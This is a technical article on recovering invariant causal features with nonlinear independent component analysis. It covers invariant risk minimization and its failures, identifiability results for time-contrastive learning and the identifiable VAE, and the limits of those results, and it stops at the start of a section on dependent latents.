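# Recovering invariant features with nonlinear independent component analysis: the models, the guarantees and the environments they need

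## Stable features hidden in mixed data, and why they are hard to recover

A predictor fitted to one dataset tends to work on more data of the same kind but often fails on data of another kind. Out-of-distribution generalization is the study of how to avoid this failure. One family of methods assumes that if certain features of the input cause the target, their relation to the target should stay the same when other things change. But an image or a sensor reading doesn't record these causes as separate variables. So these methods first infer the hidden variables that generated the data, using nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), the branch of statistics that studies when one can undo an unknown nonlinear mixing of hidden signals. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed one such method, invariant Causal Representation Learning (iCaRL).

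### Cows, camels and environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network can reach low training error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal's shape, which is the feature its builders intended it to use. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

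If all the photographs sit in one pile, nothing in the pile marks the landscape as the wrong feature. Two piles help. Suppose that 80% of the cows stand in pasture in the pictures from one country and 90% in the pictures from another. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both, but its strength differs, and the difference is evidence that the link may not hold in a third country. Each pile is an *environment*, written e: a setting in which people collect data, where some distributions differ from those in other settings and others stay the same. *Invariant features* have the same relation to the target in every environment. *Spurious features* help to predict the target in training, but their relation to it changes. (The usual practice of shuffling all the data together before training throws away exactly the information that separates the two.)

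The same problem arises well beyond animal pictures. When an intended feature and a stand-in fit the training data equally well, training error doesn't show which one a system has learned. That becomes clear only on data where the two give different predictions, which the system may not encounter until it is in use.

### A model with three variables

Lu and colleagues work with a small model that Arjovsky and colleagues had used before them. A latent variable z₁ causes the target y, and y causes a second latent variable z₂:

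z₁ = n₁,  y = z₁ + n₂,  z₂ = y + n₃

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are independent Gaussian noises with mean zero, and the environment sets their variances v₁, v₂ and v₃. (Lu and colleagues call these numbers standard deviations, but their regression formulas come out right only if the numbers are variances.)

Regressing y on z₁ alone gives a least-squares coefficient equal to the covariance of z₁ and y divided by the variance of z₁, which is v₁/v₁ = 1 in every environment. Regressing y on z₂ alone gives (v₁ + v₂)/(v₁ + v₂ + v₃), which changes with the noise levels. Regressing on both amounts to taking the best average of two noisy readings of y, with each weighted in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance. The noise variance is v₂ for z₁ and v₃ for z₂, so the weights are v₃/(v₂ + v₃) on z₁ and v₂/(v₂ + v₃) on z₂, and both depend on the environment.

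Arjovsky and colleagues use two training environments. In one of them v₁ and v₂ are both 10, in the other both 20, and v₃ is 1 throughout. The formulas then give these numbers:

| Features used | Weights when v₁ = v₂ = 10 | Weights when v₁ = v₂ = 20 | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| z₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| z₁ and z₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

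The stable predictor, which uses z₁ alone, is more than ten times worse in training. Ordinary training, which pools the data and minimizes average error (*empirical risk minimization*, ERM), therefore puts a weight of about 0.94 on z₂ and 0.06 on z₁. If the noise on z₂ then changes, say to v₃ = 100 with v₂ at 10, the pooled predictor's error jumps to about 88, while the stable predictor's stays at 10. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow environments in which something outside the system sets z₂ to a million, and only the rule "predict y by z₁" has a finite worst-case error across all the environments they allow. This is a reason to prefer z₁ only if we expect such environments. If future data resemble the training data, z₂ is a much better feature.

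Several standard remedies fail even on this toy example. Minimizing the error of the worst training environment is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors, so z₂ keeps its large weight. Selecting features whose distribution is the same in all environments would reject z₁, because v₁ changes. Invariant causal prediction searches for a set of observed variables whose regression leaves the same distribution of residuals in every environment, and it fails because v₂ changes too.

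Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention on the system that leaves the expected value of y given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the noise in y within a finite range. They state that a predictor is invariant over all the resulting environments if and only if it uses only the direct causes of y, and that these are also exactly the predictors with the smallest possible worst-case error. iCaRL relies on this link between stability and causation.

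So far z₁ and z₂ have been observed directly. In practice people observe x = f(z), where the *mixing function* f is unknown, usually nonlinear, and injective, meaning that two different settings of the latents never yield the same x. In images, causation runs between the things in the scene, not between pixels, and every pixel can depend on all of those things. Lu and colleagues point out that searching for a stable subset of the coordinates of x then cannot work, because each coordinate mixes z₁ and z₂.

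### Invariant risk minimization and its limits

Arjovsky and colleagues' answer was to learn a representation Φ of x on which one and the same classifier w is optimal in every training environment. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires the expected value of y given Φ(x) to be the same in all environments at every value of Φ(x) they share. In the three-variable model, Φ = z₁ satisfies it and Φ = (z₁, z₂) doesn't. The constraint nests one optimization inside another, which makes it very hard to handle, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They fix w at 1.0 and penalize the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. If the loss is convex,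 a gradient of zero means that w is already optimal in that environment.

The guarantee is for the linear case. The target must be a linear function of the invariant latents plus mean-zero noise that is independent of them. The observation x, with d coordinates, must be a linear function of all the latents, and some linear map must recover the invariant ones from x. The representation Φ must be linear and have rank r. There must be more than d − r + d/r training environments, which is more than seven when d = 10 and r = 5, and more than 1,090 when d = 1,000 and r = 10. These environments must also be in linear general position, meaning that their second moments differ in enough directions for each new environment to remove one degree of freedom from the set of solutions. Under those conditions, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.

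There is no such theorem for nonlinear mixing. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to formulate a nonlinear version of general position but say they couldn't prove it. They were encouraged by experiments in which two environments were often enough, and conjectured that in those problems only the causal features could match across even two environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, tested that hope in a model of their own, with infinitely many samples per environment so that only the objective itself is at issue. The label y is +1 or −1. Given y, a block of invariant latents is Gaussian with mean y·m, where m never changes, and a block of spurious latents is Gaussian with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², which differ by environment. An injective f mixes the two blocks into x. (In this model y comes first and the invariant latents follow, but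 one can just as well read the arrow the other way, since the log-odds of y are linear in those latents with fixed coefficients. Stability alone doesn't tell a cause of y from a stable effect of y.)

For linear f, whether IRM excludes spurious latents depends on their number, S, and the number of training environments, E. If E > S then, apart from degenerate cases, every predictor that meets the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious latents. If E ≤ S and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some predictor meets the constraint, uses spurious latents, and has strictly lower risk than the intended predictor. When E = S, for example, one can find a unit vector p whose inner product with μₑ equals a·σₑ² in every environment, with the same number a each time. The projection of the spurious latents on p then has mean y·a·σₑ² and variance σₑ². The optimal weight on it is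 twice the mean at y = 1 divided by the variance, which is 2a in every environment. The projection is therefore a spurious feature with a stable coefficient, and it satisfies the constraint even though its mean and variance change across environments.

The nonlinear result, which concerns the penalized version of IRM, is harsher. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw balls around the spurious means of each training environment, wide enough to hold nearly all of its samples. They define a representation Φ that returns only the invariant latents inside the balls and all the latents outside them. The share of training points outside is at most exp(−S·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8), where ε > 1 sets the radius. With S = 100 and ε = 2, that is about four in a million. The IRM penalty of this predictor shrinks with the square of that share, so in training the predictor is nearly indistinguishable from the ideal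 one. In a test environment whose spurious means lie well outside the balls, however, it matches the plain ERM classifier on almost every point. If the correlation between spurious features and label also reverses strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a term that vanishes as the test means move farther from the balls.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and nearly optimizes the IRM objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. The predictor, a function cut into pieces, also looks contrived. One could exclude it by requiring smoother functions, but the guarantee would then depend on smoothness, and someone would have to state how much smoothness the real f and the real environments allow. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose using training environments that roughly cover the space of possible ones, though they add that ERM would then do about as well.

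Other problems don't depend on nonlinearity. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give a simple setting in which IRM's optimum is an invariant predictor that generalizes worse than another available predictor. They also note that a predictor can be invariant for the true distributions but not on the finite samples available in practice.

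### What identifiability means

IRM does not recover the latents z. It searches for any Φ that passes an invariance test, and in the nonlinear case too many do. The alternative is to recover z first and then determine which latents are stable, but z may not be recoverable.

Statisticians treat this as a question of identifiability. A model is a family of distributions P_θ with a parameter θ, and it is identifiable if different parameters always generate different distributions, so that P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) illustrate this with a coin in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. If the parameter is the probability of heads, it can be estimated from enough flips. But suppose a computer draws a hidden Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads whenever the number is at least zero. The probability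 of heads then depends only on μ/σ, so μ = 1, σ = 1 gives the same probability as μ = 2, σ = 2. This model is not identifiable, so neither more flips nor a better estimator can distinguish the two settings.

Latent variables cannot be expected to match exactly across models, because x does not determine their order or units. The useful notion is *identifiable up to a transformation*, which means that the latents of any two models that fit the data equally well differ only by that transformation. Whether this is enough depends on the transformation. Reordering the latents or stretching each one separately is harmless here, because the cause of y still has a coordinate to itself. A rotation is a problem because it can mix the cause of y with other latents.

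### Why an unconditional prior never suffices

A common way to model x is to draw z from a simple prior distribution p(z) and pass it through a neural network that represents f. The variational autoencoder (VAE) does this and uses a second network to estimate z from x. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) show in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that the latents are never identifiable if the prior is unconditional (the same for every data point) and f may be any nonlinear function.

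The usual prior is a spherical Gaussian, with n independent coordinates of mean zero and variance one. Its density at a point z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Let M be a rotation and put z′ = Mz. A rotation preserves lengths and volumes, so z′ has the same distribution as z. Now define f′(z′) = f(Mᵀz′), which undoes the rotation and then applies f. Then f′(z′) = f(z) = x for every data point. The model with latents z and mixing f therefore gives the data the same distribution as the model with latents z′ and mixing f′, so no data set can distinguish them.

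Rotating two latents by 45 degrees gives z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. If z₁ represents the animal and z₂ the landscape, each new coordinate mixes the two equally, so selecting just one coordinate cannot remove the landscape.

Non-Gaussian latents make recovery possible when the mixing is linear. If they are independent, they have no rotational symmetry, and linear ICA recovers them up to order and scale. This is how it separates recorded signals into their sources. Non-Gaussianity is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear and f is unrestricted. For any prior with independent coordinates, applying each coordinate's cumulative distribution function makes it uniform, and applying the inverse Gaussian one then makes it Gaussian. Rotating the Gaussian coordinates and reversing these steps gives latents with the original distribution, but each new coordinate mixes the original ones.

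Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen went further in 1999. They showed that any random vector z, however dependent its coordinates, can be transformed into a vector g(z) whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, the first being a monotonic function of z₁ alone. The construction works one variable at a time, like Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization. With two variables, it keeps the first and replaces the second with its cumulative probability given the first. That probability is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever value the first variable takes, so it is independent of the first.

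Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) point out in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* that if this is applied to the observations instead of the latents, any observed variable, such as a single pixel, could absurdly be declared one of the hidden independent components, with other components to match. Independence alone therefore does almost nothing to identify the true latents. The theorem also applies to priors with dependent coordinates. If g maps z to independent Gaussians and M is a rotation, then z′ = g⁻¹(M g(z)) has the same distribution as z but is a complicated nonlinear mixture of its coordinates.

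### Invariance alone does not identify the latents

Everything above assumes a single data distribution. Several environments provide more information, so invariance might make recovery possible where independence can't. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility in a setting that is favorable in one respect, because it has infinitely many environments. The latents interact through a causal model, y depends on its direct causes through a function h plus noise, y causes none of the latents, and x = f(z) with f injective. In each environment an intervention fixes every latent at some constant, and every combination of constants occurs in some environment. The learner looks for a function of x that minimizes the worst squared error over all environments.

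If z were visible, h would be the unique solution. With z hidden, the composition h∘f⁻¹, which maps x directly to y, is unique on the values of x that can occur. Its two parts are not unique, because for any invertible map Ψ of the latent space, we can recover "latents" with Ψ∘f⁻¹ and predict from them with h∘Ψ⁻¹. Ψ cancels in the composition, so every prediction is the same in every environment, while the recovered latents can be any invertible distortion of the true ones.

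Bing and colleagues find that requiring h to be linear barely helps, even though Ψ has to be compatible with h. Suppose y depends only on z₁, and Ψ leaves z₁ unchanged and cubes every other latent. The predictor is still linear, but every latent except z₁ is distorted. The same happens for any linear h after a change of axes, because a scalar target constrains one direction of the latent space and leaves the other n − 1 free.

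Bing and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants only a robust predictor needs just h∘f⁻¹, which is unique, and this is awkward for the whole program of recovering the latents. But the uniqueness depends on having infinitely many environments in which interventions of any strength reach every latent, and nobody has those. With finitely many, the learner must extrapolate a nonlinear function beyond the data, which takes strong assumptions about the function. Recovering the latents makes sense if assumptions about how z is distributed are easier to defend than assumptions about how the predictor behaves far from the data. The impossibility result does not rule this out, because it concerns what the prediction problem alone determines and does not use shifts in the distribution of x between environments.

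iCaRL uses that shift. Its first step is to fit a latent-variable model whose prior depends on the label and the environment, which under conditions on how much the prior varies identifies the latents up to reordering and a separate transformation of each. Independence tests on the recovered latents then pick out the direct causes of y, and an ordinary predictor learns y from those causes alone. In a new environment, where labels are missing, the method searches for latent values that reproduce the observed x through the learned mixing function, and it passes the causes among them to the predictor.

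## How side information makes the latents identifiable

The rotation in the previous section could be absorbed into f undetected because a single prior applied to every data point. Suppose instead that the data fall into groups, we know each point's group, and the latents have a different distribution in each group while f stays the same. A rotation then goes undetected only if it is compatible with every group's prior. The more the priors differ, the fewer transformations are compatible with all of them, and under the right conditions only harmless ones remain. Researchers call the group label *side information* or an auxiliary variable, and write it u. In iCaRL, u is a label-environment pair, so "cow, first country" is one value of u and "camel, first country" is another.

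### From time segments to auxiliary variables

The idea began with time series. Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott (2014) probably gave the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues' 2018 paper on auxiliary variables. The 2014 proof required each hidden signal to have a distinct autocorrelation. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) relied instead on hidden signals whose distributions change over time, such as brain rhythms that vary in strength.

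Their method, time-contrastive learning (TCL), cuts a recording into segments, numbers them, and trains an ordinary neural network to predict from a single observation x which segment it came from. The network ends in a linear classifier that works on a feature vector h(x). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's log-odds for segment τ against segment 1 equal log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x), plus a constant. Hyvärinen and Morioka assume that within a segment each latent has the log-density λᵢ(τ)·T(zᵢ) minus a normalizing constant. For a Gaussian latent with mean zero and a changing variance, T(z) is −z²/2 and λ is one over the variance. Going from z to x adds a term for the way f stretches space, but f is the same in every segment, so the term drops out of the difference. That leaves one equation per segment:

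Σᵢ (λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1))·T(zᵢ) = w_τ·h(x) + constant

Here w_τ holds the classifier's weights for segment τ. If the λ's change in enough independent directions, solving these equations gives T(z) = A h(x) + d, where the matrix A and the vector d are unknown.

The features h(x) still differ from z because they depend on z through T and because the matrix A mixes the latents. If T is a square, for example, it loses the sign of each latent. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the sign is recoverable when T is a monotonic function of |z|. Since f is invertible, the surface where zᵢ = 0, which can be found from T(zᵢ), divides the space of x into a side with positive zᵢ and a side with negative zᵢ. The mixing by A is a more serious problem, which Hyvärinen and Morioka propose to solve by running linear ICA on h(x) as a last step. Khemakhem and colleagues object that this works only if the number of segments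 grows without limit and the distributions vary at random from one to the next. The model makes the latents independent within each segment, but linear ICA needs them to be independent in the pooled data. If two latents happen to have high variance in the same few segments, their squares are correlated in the pooled data, and with only a few segments such coincidences can't be relied on to average out.

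Hyvärinen and Morioka also tried TCL on recordings of the magnetic fields of nine people's brains. They trained it on sessions recorded while the volunteers rested, then used the learned features to tell apart four conditions (auditory, visual, tactile or no stimulation) in other sessions. Classification was consistently more accurate with these features than with those from the other methods they tested. The features are therefore useful, but the experiment can't confirm that TCL found the true latents, because nobody knows what they are in real brains.

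Hyvärinen and colleagues then replaced the time segment with any observed variable u. They assume that the latents depend on u but are independent of each other given u. This variable may be the time, the recent past of the series, a sound that accompanies an image, or a class label. To learn the latents, they train a network to distinguish true pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled u's. Their main theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u across which the slopes and curvatures of the latents' log-densities vary in 2n independent directions. The network then recovers each latent separately, up to its own invertible transformation, with no matrix A remaining.

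The theorem does not cover exponential families with a single statistic per latent (k = 1). For those, Hyvärinen and colleagues prove only the weaker result, which leaves a linear mixture unresolved. They add that Gaussian latents whose mean and variance both change are also "too simple", but this looks like a slip. Their condition for k > 1 is that the statistics' pairs of first and second derivatives are not all proportional to each other. The Gaussian statistics z and z² have the pairs (1, 0) and (2z, 2), which are not proportional, so the family qualifies.

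The side information u must contain information that x doesn't. If a function of x could serve as u, we could identify the model from x alone, which the earlier impossibility results rule out. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example x₁ = z₁ + z₂ with u = x₁. Once we fix u, knowing z₂ tells us z₁, so the latents are not independent given u. Both problems can arise when u includes the label, because people often produce labels by looking at x, and a label with several causes can make those causes dependent on each other.

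The other way around the impossibility results is to restrict f. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes a clustered prior and a restricted class of mixing functions instead of using u. *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models* (Lopez, Huetter and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a result of this kind for piecewise affine f, meaning functions made of flat pieces, like those that common neural networks compute. This result identifies the latents only up to a linear transformation, which is not enough for a method that has to pick out individual causes.

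### The iVAE model

TCL and its successor learn to unmix x but do not model how x arises. Khemakhem and colleagues put the same idea into a variational autoencoder, and the result is the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Its model has two parts:

p(x, z | u) = p_ε(x − f(z)) · p(z | u)

In the first part, x = f(z) + ε, where f is injective and otherwise arbitrary, and the noise ε has density p_ε and is independent of z. There are n latents and d observed coordinates, with n ≤ d, so a few latents can account for many pixels.

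The second part is the factorized prior. It is a product over the latents, and each factor is an exponential family:

p(zᵢ | u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u) · exp[ Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)·λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)·λᵢₖ(u) ]

The sufficient statistics Tᵢⱼ are fixed functions of the latent, and the natural parameters λᵢⱼ(u) are their weights. u affects the shape of the distribution only through these weights. The factor Qᵢ doesn't depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to one.

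Take a Gaussian latent with mean μ and variance v. If we multiply out the square in its log-density, we get

z·(μ/v) + z²·(−1/(2v)) − μ²/(2v) − ½ log(2πv)

So k = 2, the statistics are z and z², the natural parameters are μ/v and −1/(2v), Q is 1, and the last two terms sum to −log Z(u). A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 has natural parameters (0, −0.5). If it has mean 2 and variance 4 in another label-environment pair, its natural parameters there are (0.5, −0.125), but the statistics are still z and z².

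Khemakhem and colleagues fit the model using neural networks for f and for the function that maps u to the natural parameters, though a look-up table is enough for the latter when u is discrete. The encoder, the VAE's second network, takes u as well as x and produces the approximate posterior q(z | x, u). Training maximizes the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood, which is the average of log p(x, z | u) − log q(z | x, u) under q.

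A model trained with a likelihood can recover latents that a model trained on a classification task misses. Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set with two latents in which x₁ mixed both, x₂ equaled z₂, and the mean of z₂ differed strongly between segments. A classifier could therefore identify the segment from x₂ alone. TCL classified the segments accurately but failed to recover the latents, because it never had to unmix x₁. iVAE, which has to model the whole distribution of x, recovered them.

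### From equal distributions to a linear relation

Suppose that two iVAE models, one with parameters (f, T, λ) and the other with (f̃, T̃, λ̃), give x the same distribution for every u. One can think of them as the truth and a model that fits perfectly. For a given noise-free x, let z = f⁻¹(x) and z̃ = f̃⁻¹(x) be the latents that the two models assign to it. Theorem 1 of Khemakhem and colleagues states that

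T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

where T(z) is the list of all nk statistics, A is an invertible nk × nk matrix and c is a constant vector. Besides the injective f, the theorem assumes that the statistics are differentiable almost everywhere and linearly independent on every set of positive size, and that the Fourier transform of the noise density is zero at most on a set of size zero. It also needs nk + 1 values of u for which a certain matrix L, defined below, is invertible. (The independence condition has some bite. Hyvärinen and Morioka had suggested the statistics max(z, 0) and max(−z, 0) as a way to let both location and scale vary, but each of these is constant on half of the line, so that family fails it.)

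The proof begins by removing the noise. The density of x is the density of f(z) convolved with the density of the noise. A Fourier transform turns this convolution into a product, so in each model the transform of the data density is the transform of the noise-free density times that of the noise. The noise factor is the same in both models, and we can divide it out wherever it is not zero, which for Gaussian noise is everywhere. The noise-free densities of the two models therefore coincide, even though the noise leaves the latents behind a single x uncertain.

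Next, take logarithms of the noise-free densities. With J(x) for the factor by which f⁻¹ changes volumes at x, this gives

log J(x) + Σᵢ log Qᵢ(zᵢ) − Σᵢ log Zᵢ(u) + T(z)·λ(u) = the same expression with tildes

The volume factor is an unknown function of x and could be very complicated. But it doesn't involve u, and neither do the Q terms. So pick one value u₀ as a pivot and subtract its equation from the equation for another value u_l. Everything that depends on x alone cancels, and only the statistics and a constant b_l remain:

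T(z)·(λ(u_l) − λ(u₀)) = T̃(z̃)·(λ̃(u_l) − λ̃(u₀)) + b_l

This step requires f to be the same for every u. If a new environment changed the camera as well as the scene, the volume factors would differ and not cancel.

There are nk such equations, one for each u_l other than the pivot. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences λ(u_l) − λ(u₀), and let L̃ be the corresponding matrix for the other model. Together, the equations are Lᵀ T(z) = L̃ᵀ T̃(z̃) + b. If L is invertible, multiplying both sides by (Lᵀ)⁻¹ gives the theorem, with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ and c = (Lᵀ)⁻¹b. L is invertible only if the natural parameters change in nk independent directions across these values of u.

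The remaining step shows that A is invertible. When k = 1, varying the n latents moves T(z) in n independent directions. The right-hand side must vary in the same directions, which is impossible if A has rank below n. For larger k, Khemakhem and colleagues make the same argument with derivatives at k different points.

An example shows why the data contain this information. Let two Gaussian latents have mean zero, with variances (1, 1) under u₀ and (4, 1) under u₁. The log-ratio of the two densities of x is then 0.375·z₁² − 0.69. Both densities can in principle be estimated from data, so z₁² can be recovered at every x without knowing f. However, the learner doesn't know that only the first variance changed, so it knows only that the log-ratio is some linear combination of z₁² and z₂², plus a constant. The matrix A represents this ambiguity.

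### Reducing the matrix to a permutation

Theorem 2 covers the case of two or more statistics per latent. Since A is invertible, T̃(z̃) is a linear function of T(z). Each entry of T(z) depends on a single true latent, so every statistic of the recovered latents is a sum of functions that each depend on only one true latent.

For Gaussian latents with changing mean and variance, both z̃₁ and z̃₁² must be sums of functions of single true latents. With two true latents, suppose that z̃₁ = g(z₁) + h(z₂). Its square is g² + 2gh + h², which is such a sum only if g or h is constant. Each recovered latent therefore depends on just one true latent. Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general case similarly. They differentiate with respect to two different latents, which makes the left-hand side vanish, and conclude that the product of the two partial derivatives of any recovered latent is zero. The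 proof requires twice differentiable statistics and an f with second-order cross derivatives. A is then a block permutation matrix, which matches the k statistics of each recovered latent with those of one true latent. In the Gaussian case, only the order of the latents and the shift and scale of each remain undetermined.

With only one statistic, the trick with the square isn't available, so the proof of Theorem 3 uses geometry. The theorem requires a statistic that is not monotonic, such as z² for Gaussians whose variance changes, and an f with continuous partial derivatives. Suppose that z̃₁² = z₁² + z₂², which Theorem 1 alone would allow. In the plane of the true latents, the right side reaches its minimum only at the point where both latents are zero. But if the recovery is smooth and invertible, the left side reaches its minimum along a whole curve, where z̃₁ = 0. The two sides therefore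 can't be equal everywhere, so z̃₁² must depend on z₁ alone or on z₂ alone. In n dimensions, the left side reaches its minimum on a surface of dimension n − 1. Each true latent in the sum on the right lowers the dimension of that side's minimum set by one, so the sum can contain only one latent.

### What happens when only the means change

Theorem 3 doesn't apply to Gaussian latents whose mean changes with u and whose variance is fixed, because their statistic z is monotonic. Proposition 1 of Khemakhem and colleagues shows that no proof could extend the theorem to this case. As with the unconditional Gaussian prior, one can rotate the latents and undo the rotation inside f, but here one also rotates the vector of natural parameters λ(u). The inner product z·λ(u) stays the same because both vectors rotate together, and rotation doesn't change the rest of the Gaussian density. The new model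 therefore gives x exactly the same distribution for every u, but its latents are mixtures of the old ones. The same argument covers unequal variances that don't change with u, because one can first rescale every latent to variance one.

(They claim the same for exponentially distributed latents on the positive half-line. There the argument breaks down, since a rotation sends some points with positive coordinates to points with negative ones. Only the Gaussian case stands.)

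The earlier 45-degree rotation turns two latents z₁ and z₂ into z̃₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z̃₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. The covariance of the rotated latents is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₂. The table gives their distribution for several values of u.

| Means of z₁, z₂ | Variances of z₁, z₂ | Means of z̃₁, z̃₂ | Variances of z̃₁, z̃₂ | Correlation of z̃₁ and z̃₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
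| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 1.41 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6 |

If u takes only the values in the first three rows, the means move in two independent directions and L is invertible, so Theorem 1 holds in full. But the rotated latents are uncorrelated Gaussians in all three rows, and therefore independent. They satisfy the factorized prior just as the true latents do, so we cannot distinguish the two with any amount of data.

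The last row distinguishes the true latents from the rotated ones, because there the rotated latents have a correlation of 0.6, which a factorized prior cannot reproduce. For a rotation by an angle θ, the covariance is (v₁ − v₂)·sin θ·cos θ, where v₁ and v₂ are the two variances. When the variances differ, this is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, and those rotations only swap latents or flip their signs. In the fourth row both variances quadruple and the rotated latents still fit, so ruling out the rotation requires the variances to change relative to each other.

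*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) presents iVAE in the unfavorable case, with a Gaussian prior whose mean depends on the side information and whose variance is fixed at one. It therefore describes recovery up to a linear transformation. Recovering the latents separately with that prior requires a further assumption.

### What the theorem takes for granted

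The deconvolution step divides both models by the same noise factor, so it assumes additive noise with a known distribution. Suppose instead that the noise variance is unknown, and let x = z + ε, with a true latent variance of v(u) and a true noise variance of 0.5. A model with noise variance 0.2 and latent variance v(u) + 0.3 fits the data equally well, even though its latent includes part of the noise.

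An animal that is entirely behind a tree violates injectivity, because its shape has no effect on the picture.

Both models must also have the same number of latents, and in an application nobody knows the right number. Khemakhem and colleagues suggest comparing the lower bound on the likelihood across several choices. In a simulation with 80 observed coordinates and 15 true latents, they tried between 2 and 40 latents, and the bound had a visible bend at around 15. The bend may be less clear in real data. Lopez and colleagues, who study related models for comparing a data set with a background set, find that their guarantee no longer holds when the numbers of latents are wrong. Overestimating the number is known to entangle the latents badly in practice.

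Khemakhem and colleagues argue that assuming an exponential family restricts the model little, because such families can approximate any density. This is true if k, the number of statistics per latent, can grow. But k is fixed in advance, and each additional statistic per latent requires n more values of u. In practice, Khemakhem and colleagues use Gaussians.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the two models' distributions are equal at every x and u, and it does not cover distributions that are merely close. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that training finds the right class of models in the limit, but *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that this requires an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, infinite data and the global optimum. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) studies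 the contrastive methods that descend from TCL when data is limited.

### Discrete observations and the corrigendum

In the published iVAE paper, Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result extends to discrete observations. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. In their binary model, a sigmoid function turns each coordinate of f(z) into a probability, and each coordinate of x is a coin flip with that probability. They point out that a map from continuous latents to discrete observations can't be injective. The problem also shows up in the first step of the proof, because there is no additive noise to deconvolve and one needs another way to recover the distribution of the probabilities from the distribution of x. They kept a simulation with 100 binary observations and 10 latents, which they think strongly suggests that identification is possible.

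Another approach works for counts. Lopez and colleagues prove that models with Poisson noise, or negative binomial noise with a fixed shape, reduce to the noiseless case. They state this for Gaussian latents and an f built from a piecewise affine function, but the main idea is general. If a Poisson count x has a random rate m, the average of tˣ equals the average of exp(−m(1 − t)) for every t between 0 and 1. The distribution of the counts therefore determines the Laplace transform of the rate, and so the rate's distribution.

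Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, extended iVAE to neural recordings by replacing the additive noise with Poisson spike counts. They stated a version of Theorem 1 and called it a straightforward generalization, but it isn't quite that, because the deconvolution step in the iVAE proof is not available for counts. Applying the Laplace argument separately at each u supplies the missing step, and the rest of the iVAE proof can then follow.

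For binary data with coin-flip noise, however, Lopez and colleagues show with explicit counterexamples that the model is not identifiable without further assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues had conjectured otherwise. The model is not identifiable because different distributions of the underlying probabilities can produce the same data. For example, a coin comes up heads half of the time whether its probability of heads is always 0.5 or is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. With d binary observations, the data provide at most 2ᵈ − 1 numbers for each u, but the distribution of the underlying probabilities can vary in infinitely many ways. Lopez and colleagues suspect that the same holds for any observation that takes a fixed, finite set of values.

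The counterexamples don't settle how bad the ambiguity is when there are many observed variables. *Binary Independent Component Analysis* (Hyttinen, Barin-Pacela and Hyvärinen, 2021) studies a simpler model, in which latents whose distributions change over time are mixed linearly and then produce binary observations. It proves that the model is not identifiable with few observed variables, but its experiments suggest that it is identifiable with more. This is consistent with the iVAE simulation, where the model has to match 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 probabilities because there are 100 binary observed variables. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) changes the latents instead, and develops identifiable models whose latent layers are discrete.

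Taken literally, Lopez and colleagues' suspicion would also apply to ordinary digital images, since an 8-bit pixel takes only 256 values. With that many levels and thousands of pixels, treating x as continuous is probably a harmless approximation, but the theorem doesn't justify it.

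## When the latents depend on each other

The iVAE theorem guarantees that each latent can be recovered separately only if the latents are independent of each other given the label-environment pair u. That assumption fails when the target has two or more causes.

### Two causes of one target

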